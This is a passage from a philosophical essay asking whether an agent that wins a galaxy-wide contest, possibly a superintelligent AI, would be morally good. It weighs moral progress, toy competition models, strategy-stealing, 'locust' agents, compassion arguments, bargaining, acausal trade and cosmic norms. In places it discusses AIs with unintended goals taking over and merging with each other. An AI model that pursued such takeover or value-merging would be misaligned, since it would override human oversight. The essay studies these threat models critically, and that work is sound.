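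The history of slavery also suggests that the pressure from injustice can be weak. According to The Philosopher, Greek and Roman law allowed owners to beat their slaves, kill them or work them to death. This injustice produced resistance, yet slavery lasted for many more centuries. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christopher Brown, a historian of the abolitionist movement, argues that the way slavery became unacceptable suggests that moral progress is far from inevitable. This is compatible with Cohen's claim, since one cause among several can make an outcome more likely without making it certain. But to predict what a future ruler will be like, the commentator needs a cause strong enough to prevail.

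### Liberal convergence

Over the last few centuries, societies across the world have moved towards what Michael Huemer calls liberal values, such as equality, respect for individuals and opposition to needless violence. Most have abolished slavery, judicial torture and duelling, and most have given women the vote. Biological evolution is too slow to explain this. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), Huemer argued that if moral opinions were only products of culture or prejudice, we would expect them to change in various directions. He thought the best explanation for the shared trend is that liberal values are correct and that people have gradually come to see this.

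If Huemer is right, humans can discover moral truths by thinking about them, and perhaps the victor can too. He is a non-naturalist and thinks that people grasp these truths by intuition. His argument is meant to show that people have been getting closer to the truth, but it does not explain how moral facts that cause nothing could have guided them.

Huemer's critics think other causes explain the trend. Nathan Cofnas, in *A Debunking Explanation for Moral Progress* (2020), argued that many people favour liberal values out of self-interest. He added that richer societies are better at suppressing violence and make empathy easier, but that empathy, as a product of evolution, is no guide to independent moral truth. Jeroen Hopster, in a reply to Huemer the same year, pointed to trade, technology, education and the need for societies to cooperate as they come into closer contact. If these explanations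 are adequate, the trend would probably have occurred whether or not liberal values were correct, so it is little evidence that they are, though the explanations do not prove them wrong.

The strength of Huemer's argument also depends on how independent the societies were. Suppose again that the two theories start at 50 per cent each, and that any one society has a 60 per cent chance of believing the true one. If ten societies reach the same view independently, the odds in its favour are 1.5<sup>10</sup> to 1, or a probability of about 98 per cent. If one society reached the view and the other nine copied it, the probability is only 60 per cent. Liberal countries have been among the richest and best armed in the world for two centuries, and they have spread their institutions through trade, empire and victory in war. To the extent that other countries became liberal in these ways, the convergence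 reflects what the powerful believed and cannot show that they were right.

### Victims who cannot resist

Railton's mechanism relies on injustice causing losses for those who commit it. If a ruler gains *g* from mistreating a group and loses *r* because the group resists, a selfish ruler has a reason to stop only when *r* is greater than *g*. But *r* depends on what the victims can do, so it can fall to zero as the ruler grows stronger, even if the victims suffer just as much. The injustice could then be as serious as before, because its seriousness depends largely on what happens to them.

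American slaveholders were powerful, but they needed their slaves to work, and slaves could work slowly, break tools or run away. A victor with machines to do its work wouldn't need our labour. It could put down a revolt without losing anything, or prevent one by watching everyone all the time. If it wanted our planet for its spheres, our discontent would give it no reason to compromise, and it might not notice that discontent.

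Morality can improve even when victims cannot resist, if other people with some power sympathize with them. Many countries, for example, have laws against cruelty to animals. Enslaved people in the British colonies did rebel, but they also had allies in Britain with votes, newspapers and seats in Parliament. Once a single agent is overwhelmingly strong, however, nobody else has enough power to act on their sympathy effectively. *Moral Teleology*, Hanno Sauer's book on moral progress, is more optimistic than most of this literature. It argues that societies tend to improve when certain mechanisms are combined with the right institutions, but a ruler without rivals can close any institution it finds inconvenient.

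The commentator's best reply is that the victor wasn't always overwhelmingly strong. It may have spent thousands of years among rivals who could punish it for treating them badly, and may have learned to be fair before it won. If it came to value fairness for its own sake, it might go on being fair to people who could no longer hurt it. But if it had only learned to avoid punishment, it would lose that reason to be fair once no one could punish it.

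## Does competition favour good agents?

Rivals might teach a victor to be fair. Some people also claim that a long contest eliminates cruel agents, so whoever is left at the end will probably be good. This could be true even if moral facts influence no one and intelligence makes no one kinder, as long as good agents win more often than bad ones.

### Huxley and Teilhard

The phrase "survival of the fittest" makes the claim sound like established biology. Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, warned against reading it that way in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). He suspected that people confuse "fittest" with "best" and then hear moral praise in "best". But which creatures are fittest depends on the conditions. If our hemisphere grew cold again, he said, the survivors might be lichens, microscopic algae and the organisms that turn snow red. Their survival would not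 make them morally better than the animals that froze. In the Prolegomena he added a year later, Huxley wrote that survivors are the forms best adapted to the conditions, and "in that respect, and only in that respect, the fittest".

Huxley also thought that moral conduct is a handicap in the struggle for existence. Creatures succeed in that struggle by pushing rivals aside, while morality requires people to restrain themselves and help others survive. He accepted that evolution had produced our moral feelings, but thought it had produced our immoral ones too, so a murderer follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He concluded that societies improve by resisting the struggle for existence rather than imitating it.

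Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), feared that human society would lose a fight with the cosmos. Huxley had a partial answer in his notes to the lecture. Society is part of evolution but can restrain the rest of it, just as the governor of a steam engine is part of the engine but controls its speed. John Dewey argued in an 1898 essay on the lecture, also called *Evolution and Ethics*, that the conditions to which human beings must adapt include other human beings, with their laws, habits and expectations. A robber, for example, may be badly adapted to a society that imprisons robbers.

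The fittest agents could be good wherever other agents reward goodness or punish its absence, but being the fittest does not by itself make an agent the best morally. Whether the galactic contest favours good agents depends on which traits help agents win.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, thought that evolution as a whole leads towards goodness. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published after his death in 1955, he argued that matter tends to form more and more complex arrangements, and that more complex creatures are more conscious. He believed that human minds were joining into a single layer of thought around the earth, and that this process would end at the "Omega Point", where minds would unite with one another and with God through love. Wójtowicz (2025), in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, lists him among the forerunners of transhumanism,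 the movement that hopes to transform human beings through technology. Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) makes a similar argument without the theology. It claims that ethics and empathy hold civilisations together, and that they grow in leading networks, apparently as a direct function of the networks' complexity.

Teilhard's confidence came largely from his faith. He thought an asteroid would not wipe out humanity, because evolution had to reach its goal. This will reassure only people who already believe that evolution has a goal. Even he allowed that evil might keep growing alongside good until the end. The secular version has a different weakness. If empathy grows because it holds a network together, we have no reason yet to expect it to extend to anyone outside the network. A modern army is a very complex network, and its soldiers may be devoted to one another without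 being gentle with the enemy.

### Two illustrative models

Simple arithmetic can show what the claim depends on. Both models here are illustrations, and their figures are not estimates of anything.

In the first model, agents vary in power and in goodness. Each quality follows the bell curve of a normal distribution, and the correlation between them is 0.3, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. If we measure both qualities in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, an agent's expected goodness is 0.3 times its power. Only about one agent in 30,000 is more than 4 standard deviations above average in power. An agent exactly 4 above average has an expected goodness of

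0.3 × 4 = 1.2

standard deviations above average. Individual agents vary around this figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3<sup>2</sup>), or about 0.95, so this one has about a 90 per cent chance of being better than average.

That result is encouraging for such a weak correlation, but being better than average may not be enough. If an agent must be at least 2 standard deviations above average before anyone should trust it with a galaxy, the chance that this one qualifies is only about 20 per cent. The average contender might also be appalling. The result also depends on the correlation being positive. If it is −0.3, we should expect the same agent to be 1.2 standard deviations *below* average, and its chance of being above average falls to about 10 per cent.

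In the second model, two agents start with equal resources. The selfish one reinvests everything and grows by 5 per cent a period. The generous one spends part of its income on others and grows by 4.5 per cent. After 1,000 periods, the selfish agent is larger by a factor of

(1.05 / 1.045)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 118,

and the generous agent holds less than 1 per cent of what they own between them. Even if the generous agent had started out ten times larger, it would have lost its lead after about 480 periods.

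This result depends on the assumption that goodness slows growth, and the opposite assumption reverses it. Suppose helping others brings the generous agent so many allies and trading partners that it grows by 5.5 per cent instead. After 1,000 periods it will be about 116 times as large as the selfish one.

In the growth model, a contest can create or destroy the link between power and goodness that the correlation model assumes. Powerful agents might tend to be good at first, but if goodness slows them down even slightly, selfish agents will be the most powerful after a long enough contest. The length of the contest alone therefore shouldn't reassure the commentator, because small advantages grow over time whether good or selfish agents have them.

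The generous agent's position may be better than it looks. After 1,000 periods it has grown to more than ten billion billion times its original size, so being smaller harms it only if the selfish agent can take what it has. Their growth would also have to stop much sooner, because no galaxy could hold either of them. After 100 periods, the selfish agent is only about 1.6 times larger than the generous one.

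### Can goodness compete?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed these problems in his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (July 2025). He starts from the worry that more powerful agents win contests, so an agent improves its chances whenever it trades some goodness for power. He compares consciousness to holidays. A demanding employer gives people only as much time off as they need to keep working, and extreme competition might similarly eliminate consciousness if unconscious workers were cheaper.

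Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two versions of the worry. One concerns races that everybody would rather avoid, such as arms races. Two civilisations might use up most of their resources racing to reach new galaxies first, though both would prefer to go slowly and have more left at the end. Good agents have no special disadvantage in such a race, since waste also leaves a paperclip maximiser with fewer paperclips. Everyone therefore has a reason to agree to stop, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help them make reliable agreements. Whether such agreements would amount to morality is a separate question.

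In the other version, good agents might lose even if nobody wastes anything, just as the generous agent loses in the growth model. That agent might avoid losing by delaying its generosity. If it reinvests everything for 1,000 periods, it will be as large as its selfish rival and can then spend half of an enormous fortune on others.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states this idea for a contest between people and AI systems with different aims. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", which they can later use for whatever they want. The name comes from a mathematical argument about games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy,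 because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy himself.

Suppose that people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an AI with different aims controls 1 per cent. Christiano reports an argument by Jessica Taylor that if the people divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI at acquiring influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI, so people would keep their 99 per cent. In Carlsmith's example, a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competes with a paperclip maximiser. The two can behave identically until the end, when one makes happy creatures and the other makes paperclips.

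If the assumption holds, competition favours neither good agents nor bad ones. The winner would be as likely to be good as the contenders were at the start, so its victory would be no evidence that it is good.

Good agents may not always be able to copy their rivals. The most effective strategy may be terrible. An agent that ran slave camps for 1,000 periods in order to be kind afterwards would have caused much of the suffering it wanted to prevent. Even if it merely postponed its help, the people who needed it in the meantime would be dead. A good agent may also refuse to lie or steal on principle, or may have frail human beings to protect while its rival has nobody. It will probably stop to ask whether its plans are cruel, and a less thoughtful rival can use that time to get ahead. It also has to make sure that its values do not change over the centuries, while a rival that does not mind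 what its descendants want can skip this work.

*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's essay, adds that some goals are easier to check and to coordinate around. Counting paperclips is easier than measuring justice, so an organisation devoted to paperclips may find it easier to keep its members working towards its aim. It also points out that Taylor's argument applies only where one side's gain is always the other's loss. In the real world, an agent can gain by threatening to destroy things that others value but it does not. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Wei Dai objected that people may be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand.

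Bad agents can have these handicaps too. A tyrant may refuse on principle to trade with people he despises, or may insist on protecting a useless son. A sadist who spends money on torture chambers grows more slowly, just as a philanthropist does by giving to charity. In the growth model, cruelty therefore has no advantage over kindness, and the agents that do best are those that spend only on growth.

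### Agents that value only growth

Carlsmith calls agents of this kind locusts, though he later regretted the name because it made them sound like pests. They want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and they have no further use for what they consume. Suppose an agent could reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster by burning the whole of the one it was in. A locust would burn it, but a paperclip maximiser would not, because it wants the metal.

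Copying the locust does not help a good agent, because a perfect imitation would burn everything the agent had hoped to use. An agreement to slow down does not help either, because the locust enjoys the race and would gain nothing from ending it. It also likes building weapons, so it has no reason to want an arms race to stop.

Carlsmith admits that he chose the locust from all possible sets of values because it would be so hard to compete with, and a real contest might never produce one. But he thinks there would be some pressure in that direction, because an agent that first wants power as a means and gradually comes to want it for its own sake has a slight advantage over one that still wants to use it for something else.

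Locusts might also fail to conquer much, because distances in space are so great that whoever reaches a galaxy first might be able to defend it with few resources. One reader of the talk thought it about 80 per cent likely that defenders would have the advantage, and estimated that allowing locusts to compete freely would reduce the future's value by about 20 per cent. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. He also doubts that agents can be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in the sea but loses to it on land. Huxley said much the same about fitness, and this is a problem for the correlation model, which measures each agent's power with one number.

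Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, such as a ban on creating locusts. This also frightens him, because an authority strong enough to stop every dangerous competitor could become a tyrant like Cronus, who ate his children after hearing that one of them would overthrow him. Huxley's Prolegomena offers a gentler comparison, to a gardener who pulls up weeds so that plants that would die on the open hillside can live. But the gardener must already be powerful and want the right plants. If Carlsmith and Huxley are right, a good future depends on good agents having enough power to restrain competition before it is over, and the commentator cannot rely on competition to produce those agents.

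### What unlimited competition might leave

A future full of locusts might still contain something of value. Locusts would need to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent and keep learning. Nobody knows what makes a creature conscious, but Carlsmith thinks it is possible that any intelligent agent with a detailed understanding of itself is conscious. If so, competition could not remove consciousness without also removing abilities that help agents win. He is less hopeful that locusts would feel pleasure, though pleasure might be closely connected with getting what one wants, and locusts would still want things.

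Some people think that beauty is just efficient design, which competition would preserve. Carlsmith answers that missiles are not very beautiful and that factories are only "okay". Locusts might cooperate, and friendship might grow out of this, but he doubts that they would be kind to the weak. A world of constant competition might be as varied as a rainforest, with strategies always changing, whereas a paperclip maximiser would fill the galaxy with identical objects.

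A listener suggested that such a world might contain good things that nobody has thought of yet. Carlsmith replied that we should not normally expect something specific to appear by accident. He thinks a world of unlimited competition might well be very bad, and compares it to nature today, which some people have mixed feelings about and others view much more gloomily.

These possibilities are not enough to support the commentator's claim that the victor would be good, because an agent can be conscious, clever and elegant without treating anyone well. At most, they support the claim that the universe would contain some good things. Consciousness also makes suffering possible, so a world with more consciousness could be worse.

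### Cannon's compassion argument

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, expects posthumans to be benevolent because they have survived their own technology. He has been developing this reasoning since 2008 as part of his New God Argument, which he first formulated with Joseph West. Its conclusion is that anyone who trusts in humanity's superhuman future should also trust that something like God exists. According to *New God Argument (Version 3.3)* (Cannon, 2016), humanity's "decentralized destructive capacity" will probably keep increasing, so humanity will probably stagnate or destroy itself unless it becomes more compassionate.

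Suppose a civilisation has a billion people, each of whom owns a weapon that could kill everyone. If each person has a one in a billion chance of using it in a given year, the civilisation has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving that year and will almost certainly not last a century. Such a civilisation can survive for long only if almost nobody is willing to use the weapon.

Cannon (2026), in *New God Argument Version 4.0*, sets out three possibilities and assumes that at least one of these statements is true:

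1. Humanity will probably become extinct before it becomes a superhuman civilisation.
2. As a superhuman civilisation, we will probably centralise power. (Cannon calls this the Singleton Hypothesis, since a singleton is a single agent in overall control.)
3. Superhuman civilisations would probably be more compassionate than we are.

He then assumes that we will probably survive and will probably decentralise power, and concludes that superhuman civilisations would probably be more compassionate than we are. He does not claim to have proved this. He thinks we may have practical and moral reasons to trust his assumptions, and even to make them true.

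Wójtowicz examined a 2022 version and found that its reasoning is valid only if "probably" means above 50 per cent. He cites a survey in which people's interpretations of the word ranged from 45 to 85 per cent. If 45 per cent were enough, an event and its opposite could both be probable. Cannon can easily fix this by stating what he means by the word.

The assumption that one of the three statements must be true is harder to defend. Suppose that a surviving civilisation has a 60 per cent chance of decentralising power, and that a decentralised civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of being more compassionate than we are. If centralised civilisations are never more compassionate than we are, the chance that a surviving civilisation will be is only 48 per cent. Someone could therefore think that decentralisation is probable and would probably bring greater compassion, but still reject all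 three statements.

A civilisation could also survive a billion deadly weapons without compassion, by locking them up, inventing defences against them, or watching everyone constantly. Cannon might count constant surveillance as centralised power, but locks and defences need not be centralised. He also supports his optimism by observing, in a passage that Wójtowicz quotes, that violence has decreased as governments have become more powerful. This seems to count against him, since a strong government that disarms its citizens has centralised destructive power.

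### Benevolence or restraint

In *New God Argument (Version 3.2)*, Cannon (2015) added the word "decentralized" to the compassion argument. He explained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that the word allows for the possibility, which he considered unlikely, that highly centralised destructive capacity would not require more cooperation or compassion. In *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, Cannon (2024) says that intelligent agents tend to cooperate when their power is roughly equal, and that at its limit this cooperation becomes "practically indistinguishable" from compassion.

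The difference may be hard to see while power is roughly equal. A shopkeeper who is honest only because he fears losing customers behaves like one who cares about them, until he serves someone who cannot count and will never return. When a listener suggested to Carlsmith that competition might reward goodness, as markets reward firms for giving people what they want, he replied that markets satisfy the wishes of those who can pay. Similarly, rivals who can destroy one another have a reason to consider each other's interests, but that threat gives them no reason to consider the interests of anyone who cannot harm them.

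Suppose 1,000 civilisations acquire terrible weapons. Of these, 100 are benevolent towards everyone, 300 are restrained, and 600 are reckless. The restrained ones keep the peace with anyone who could hurt them and do as they like with everybody else. Half of the benevolent and half of the restrained civilisations survive, but only 1 per cent of the reckless ones. That leaves 50 benevolent, 150 restrained and 6 reckless.

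The weapons destroyed mostly reckless civilisations, which raised the share of benevolent ones from 10 per cent to about 24 per cent, so survival is some evidence of benevolence. But there are still three restrained civilisations for every benevolent one, because the weapons destroyed both kinds at the same rate.

Kindness to the powerless would change that ratio only if it helped a civilisation survive, and perhaps it does. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that sincere moral feelings can benefit the people who have them, because others can often recognise such feelings and prefer partners who will not cheat when nobody is watching. Superhuman minds might be much better than we are at recognising sincerity. A weak neighbour might also become strong later and remember how others treated it. But a partner mainly needs to know that an agent is loyal to its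 *partners*, and many people have been loyal friends and cruel masters. Even if all the benevolent civilisations in the example survived, they would make up only 100 of the 256 survivors, or about 39 per cent.

Cannon recounts in *Compassion Argument* that Joshua Fox similarly distinguished instrumental benevolence, which serves some other aim, from axiomatic benevolence, which an agent values for its own sake, and argued that superintelligence guarantees neither. Cannon's reasoning about equals supports instrumental benevolence much better than axiomatic benevolence.

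Wójtowicz asks whom superhumans would show compassion to: one another, animals, or artificial minds. The question is especially awkward for Cannon because his New God Argument also concludes that a superhuman civilisation probably created our world. We have no weapons that could threaten such a creator, so its need to get along with its equals is little evidence of how it would treat us.

Two early versions of Cannon's argument, which he now regards as special cases of the current one, deal more directly with the weak. In one, he argued that if advanced civilisations within reach could have stopped our progress, they must be at least benevolent enough to have let us come this far. This would be good evidence if we knew that such civilisations existed and had noticed us, but they may have left us alone only because they never came across us. In the other, he argued that our creators probably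 treat us at least as kindly as they think their own creators should treat them. That would be fair, but they may not care about fairness, and being kind to us will not make their own creators kinder unless those creators are watching and choose to reward it.

The compassion argument also does not cover an agent that has won the whole galaxy, because Cannon applies it only to "non-singleton" superintelligence. It gives reasons to expect good behaviour while several agents hold comparable power, which is no longer true once one of them has won. Cannon accepts that evil superintelligence may arise from time to time and calls for constant vigilance and technological countermeasures against it, but these can work only while somebody is still strong enough to use them.

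We also can't assume that an agent that learned to be fair among rivals would stay fair once they were gone. Over many generations, birds that settle on islands without predators often lose the ability to fly, because wings use energy and no longer save lives. A victorious agent could lose the habit of fairness much faster, since it can decide to stop being fair.

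## Do bargains among powerful agents add up to morality?

Once the winner has taken its galaxy, nobody there can force it to bargain. But other galaxies may have winners of their own, and some writers expect these agents to reach agreements that amount to a moral law. If those writers are right, the commentator's argument doesn't require the winner to be kind, because even a selfish winner would gain by keeping the agreements.

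### Dividing ten units

Suppose two agents, X and Y, both want the same 10 units of energy. A war would use up 2 units and leave X with 6 and Y with 2. If they avoid war and split the 2 saved units equally, X gets 7 and Y gets 3. John Nash's theory of bargaining (1950) gives the same answer. Under that theory, the agents agree on the division that maximises the product of their gains over what war would leave them. If *x* is X's share, that product is (*x* − 6)(8 − *x*), which is greatest when *x* is 7.

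Both agents do better than they would in a war. But Y gets 3 units only because it could have kept 2 by force. If X invents a weapon that would let it win 7.5 units and leave Y with 0.5, the same reasoning gives X 8.5 and Y 1.5, though Y has done nothing to deserve less.

We can add a third being, Z, which lives on the energy that X and Y are dividing. Z has no weapons and nothing to sell, so it can't make war worse or peace better for X and Y. They can ignore it, and it gets nothing. Z will do better only if one of them cares about it. Y might give up one of its 3 units to keep Z alive. The bargain does not create this concern, and it would accommodate cruelty just as well. If X enjoyed tormenting Z and Y did not mind, X could do it without giving anyone anything in return.

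Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), considers beings like Z: rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but strictly speaking we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing that we wanted. In his view, the rules of justice exist because they are useful to people who can help and hurt one another, so they would have no use between such unequal parties.

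Hume adds that Europeans were so much more powerful than American Indians that they were tempted to think they stood in this relation to them, and they abandoned humanity as well as justice. He expected compassion to protect the weak where justice does not, but his own example shows how easily it fails. He was also writing about human beings, most of whom have some compassion, and the victor may have none.

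The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality without relying on compassion. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argues that self-interested people have reason to accept moral constraints, since everyone does better when people keep their agreements. He thinks it can be rational for people to keep an agreement even when breaking it would benefit them more, because those disposed to keep their word, if others can detect it, get offers of cooperation that cheats do not.

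Gauthier's rule would also split the 2 units between X and Y equally, but he excludes from the starting point any advantage that someone gained by making others worse off than they would have been without him. Suppose X and Y would have 4 units each if they left each other alone, and X could get 6 only by attacking. Gauthier would start from 4 and 4, and the agreement would give them 5 each.

Gauthier defends this restriction with a story about masters and slaves. A young master proposes to free the slaves on condition that they go on serving, which would spare the slaves the whip and the masters the expense of using it. Everyone would be better off than under slavery. But without the threat of the whip, the former slaves would have no reason to keep serving. He concludes that people will willingly comply only with agreements that began from a fair position.

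The argument works where the strong need willing compliance. But if X can watch Y constantly and punish it easily, an unfair agreement will last. A fair starting point does not help Z either, since Z has nothing to offer. Gauthier acknowledged that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality of mutual advantage. Most people would conclude that he had left something out. If they are right, agreements among agents who can benefit one another are at most part of morality.

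### Alexander's superentity

In *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a bargain that is supposed to include everyone. He published it on April Fools' Day, joking that atheist tradition lets laypeople speculate about God only on that day, when they can say they are kidding. Whether or not he believed the story, we can ask whether its steps work.

He begins with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but each has a computer with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each can use it to find out whether the other would agree to cooperate and keep the agreement. If both would, they cooperate without having to trust each other. This is acausal trade, a deal between parties who cannot influence each other but can each predict what the other will do.

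Alexander next imagines that humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. A war would waste resources, and the loser might do terrible damage to thwart the winner. They could divide the universe, but Alexander thinks they would do better to merge. If both agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning, they can rewrite themselves as a single agent that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The new agent can use each resource for whichever product it suits best, and no third party can play one half off against the other. Alexander calls this a values handshake.

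A creature with no chance of winning a war would get no weight in such a merger, just as Z got no energy. Alexander tries to solve this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. God tells you that he has tossed a coin. If it had come up tails, he would have given you $1,000,000, but only if he predicted that you would pay him $5 on heads. It came up heads, and he asks for the $5. Paying now gains you nothing. But before the toss, being the sort of person who pays was worth

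0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5 = $499,997.50

on average, so anyone designing an AI would want it to pay. Alexander then imagines a poor man who asks a rich man for help, on the ground that he would have helped if their positions had been reversed and he had predicted the same of the rich man. Someone who would pay God might pay the poor man too. Powerful agents might likewise give weak ones more weight than their strength would earn, because they could have been the weak ones.

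Finally, Alexander borrows the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every consistent mathematical structure exists as a universe, and adds that simpler universes exist "more" in some sense. A superintelligence could then calculate what superintelligences in the simplest other universes are like, and trade with them acausally. He expects them all to merge into one "superentity" that maximises the total utility of everyone willing to join. He says this goal is just the moral law, at least according to utilitarians. The superentity might reward good people by running simulations of them that carry on from the moment they die.

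The step from the pact to the moral law is faulty. The pact maximises the utility of entities "willing to join the pact", but when Alexander identifies it with the moral law, he drops those words and speaks of all the entities in the universe. These include caged hens, which cannot join a pact. He gives three reasons why the superentity would care about mortals. Altruistic species will have created some of its members, mortals may build a new member that is fond of its makers, and mortals may earn provisional membership by doing what the superentity wants. But the first reason depends on altruism that members already have when they enter the bargain, and the other two don't cover hens, which can neither build a superintelligence nor earn membership.

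"Utility" also changes its meaning. Many utilitarians want to maximise well-being, but a paperclip maximiser's utility depends on how many paperclips there are, whether or not it feels anything. The pact could therefore fill galaxies with paperclips that nobody enjoys, and a utilitarian who thinks that satisfying any preference is good would have to call this morally good. The members must also decide how many paperclips are worth one thumbtack, or one life saved. Each will favour a scale that gives its own goals more weight, so they will have to bargain over the scale too, and the strong may again do better.

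### Would the trade work, and what would it produce?

Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argues that superintelligences in separate universes could not trade at all. Heinen says a perfect simulation of a universe would be a real universe, because it would be exactly like one. Alexander assumes that real universes cannot communicate, so Heinen concludes that an AI could not look inside its own perfect simulation. But Alexander's assumption is about universes that are separate from each other. A simulated universe, however real, is part of the universe that contains the computer running it, so the computer's owner could still observe it.

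Heinen is more persuasive about imperfect simulations. A small error in a simulation would grow over time, and an AI that can't observe the other universe could never discover it. A simple AI would also fall behind when simulating a more complex one. The traders would therefore need to agree to limit their complexity, but they could reach that agreement only through the kind of trade that the limit is supposed to make possible.

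Trade does not require perfect prediction, though. Suppose that two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma get 3 points each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both betray. If only one betrays, the traitor gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If the other player does the same as you with probability *p*, you can expect 3*p* points from cooperating and 5(1 − *p*) + *p* from betraying. Cooperating has the higher expected score if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Old friends may well predict each other this accurately without simulating each other's brains. Nobody knows whether a mind in one universe could predict a mind in another this accurately. The calculation also treats your own choice as evidence of what the other player will do, and many decision theorists think you should ignore such evidence when your choice does not *cause* the other player's.

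Even a successful pact might have values that horrify us. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of notes on the essay, finds it plausible that most superintelligences will follow a single universal law, but expects the law to look mostly alien to us. Civilisations may usually make mistakes when they give their AIs goals, in which case most superintelligences would want things their makers never intended, and the pact would reflect those wants. Suppose that 900 of its 1,000 members have accidental goals such as making paperclips, and the other 100 care about every sentient being. If all members have equal weight, the pact would devote a tenth of the multiverse to sentient beings. That could do them a great deal of good, but the pact's law would not be the moral law, because it would devote the rest to accidental goals.

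Equal weighting also requires deciding what to count. If every entity counts, Issawiki points out, those that reproduce fastest will get the largest share. Issawiki also gives a reason to doubt that every superintelligence would join. Agents that start with different ways of making decisions may keep them however often they rewrite themselves. Some would then never trade acausally, and the pact's members would have no reason to care about the universes those agents control.

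### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a 2024 draft, Bostrom argues more cautiously that there may be norms at the largest scale, and that if there are, we have reason to respect them. He does not predict a merger or a utilitarian law.

Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists because one could exist in several ways. If we live in a computer simulation, somebody is running it. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, and a finite universe might still be large enough to hold many. Some theories in physics imply that there are other universes. A god would count as a host, and so would superintelligences that human beings create later. Bostrom qualifies these arguments, noting for instance that the part of the universe we can observe may well contain no other civilisation.

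These considerations support the view that powerful beings exist, but not that they agree with one another, and Bostrom allows that members of the host might ignore or fight each other. He suggests several ways they could come to share norms. They could develop them through contact, as people do, or they could model one another's choices and adjust their own accordingly without ever meeting. Even enemies might favour a common rule, just as two countries at war may both wish that someone strong enough would stop them.

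Members might also come to want the same things independently, perhaps because enlightened minds agree or because advanced societies all develop in the same direction. Bostrom also mentions that when makers fail to control their AIs' goals, nearly all of those AIs might go wrong in the same way. The host would then be in harmony because its members shared a defect. So if we learned that powerful agents everywhere had reached the same values, we would need to know why before taking comfort from it.

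Bostrom says we could have prudential reasons to respect cosmic norms, since the host might be able to help or harm us. He also offers three possible moral reasons. The norms might be part of what morality is, ordinary moral duties to defer might apply to them, or the host might know more about morality than we do.

### Could cosmic norms be part of morality?

*Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom 2022) describes how norms could be part of morality. People learn to predict what will make others angry, and groups develop norms through agreements in which powerful and prestigious members have more say. A society's moral norms are the pattern its praise and blame would follow if slightly idealised, such as by correcting plain errors of fact. If villagers condemn a woman for poisoning a well she never touched, their mistaken condemnation does not reveal a norm against what she actually did. Since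 small communities exist inside larger ones, Bostrom thinks norms may form a hierarchy, with those of the cosmic host at the top as a "higher morality".

This looks like might makes right on the largest possible scale. The host is defined as the beings whose preferences dominate, so if its norms make up higher morality, that is because those beings dominate. In the later draft, Bostrom adds to the worry by suggesting that cosmic norms might reflect preferences weighted by resources or power. He lists possible voting rules, including one vote per person, one vote per civilisation, and more votes for more powerful civilisations. He says that we ought not to insist on whichever seems fairest to us if the cosmic order is different.

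Suppose X has seven votes in the cosmic order, Y has three and Z has none, and X and Y vote to burn Z for fuel. If cosmic norms constitute morality, burning Z is right. This is still voluntarism, with the will of a group in place of the will of a single agent, and Z has no more reason to welcome it.

Bostrom himself asks whether his account comes too close to the saying, which goes back to Thucydides, that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". He answers that norms protecting the weak may still have arisen. An elite faction may have offered ordinary people a deal to defeat a rival faction, or people with altruistic feelings may have supported such norms. A rule can also cover more than anyone expected. A group might adopt "Help anyone in need!" because it benefits the members, then meet many needy strangers.

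These replies show that norms made largely by the powerful can protect the weak, but each relies on something besides power over the weak. The elite needed ordinary people's help, which gave those people leverage. The altruists already cared about others. The group that met the needy strangers could have narrowed its rule to exclude them if nobody in the group wanted to help.

Bostrom also thinks that even if we had developed the norm "Might makes right", it may still have been wrong to treat friendless and powerless people however we liked. His reason is that "wrong" may be what the philosopher Saul Kripke called a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible situation. For example, "water" refers to H2O even when we imagine a planet whose rivers contain some other liquid. If "wrong" refers in this way to what *our* norms condemn, cruelty would still have been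 wrong in a society that approved of it. People there could truthfully say "Might makes right" in their own language, but they would mean something different by it than we do.

Bostrom then wonders what difference this makes, and it is hard to see that it makes much. The victims of that society would suffer just as much however we described it. And if the strongest members of our own society shaped the norms that gave "wrong" its reference, making the reference rigid would only tie the word permanently to their preferences.

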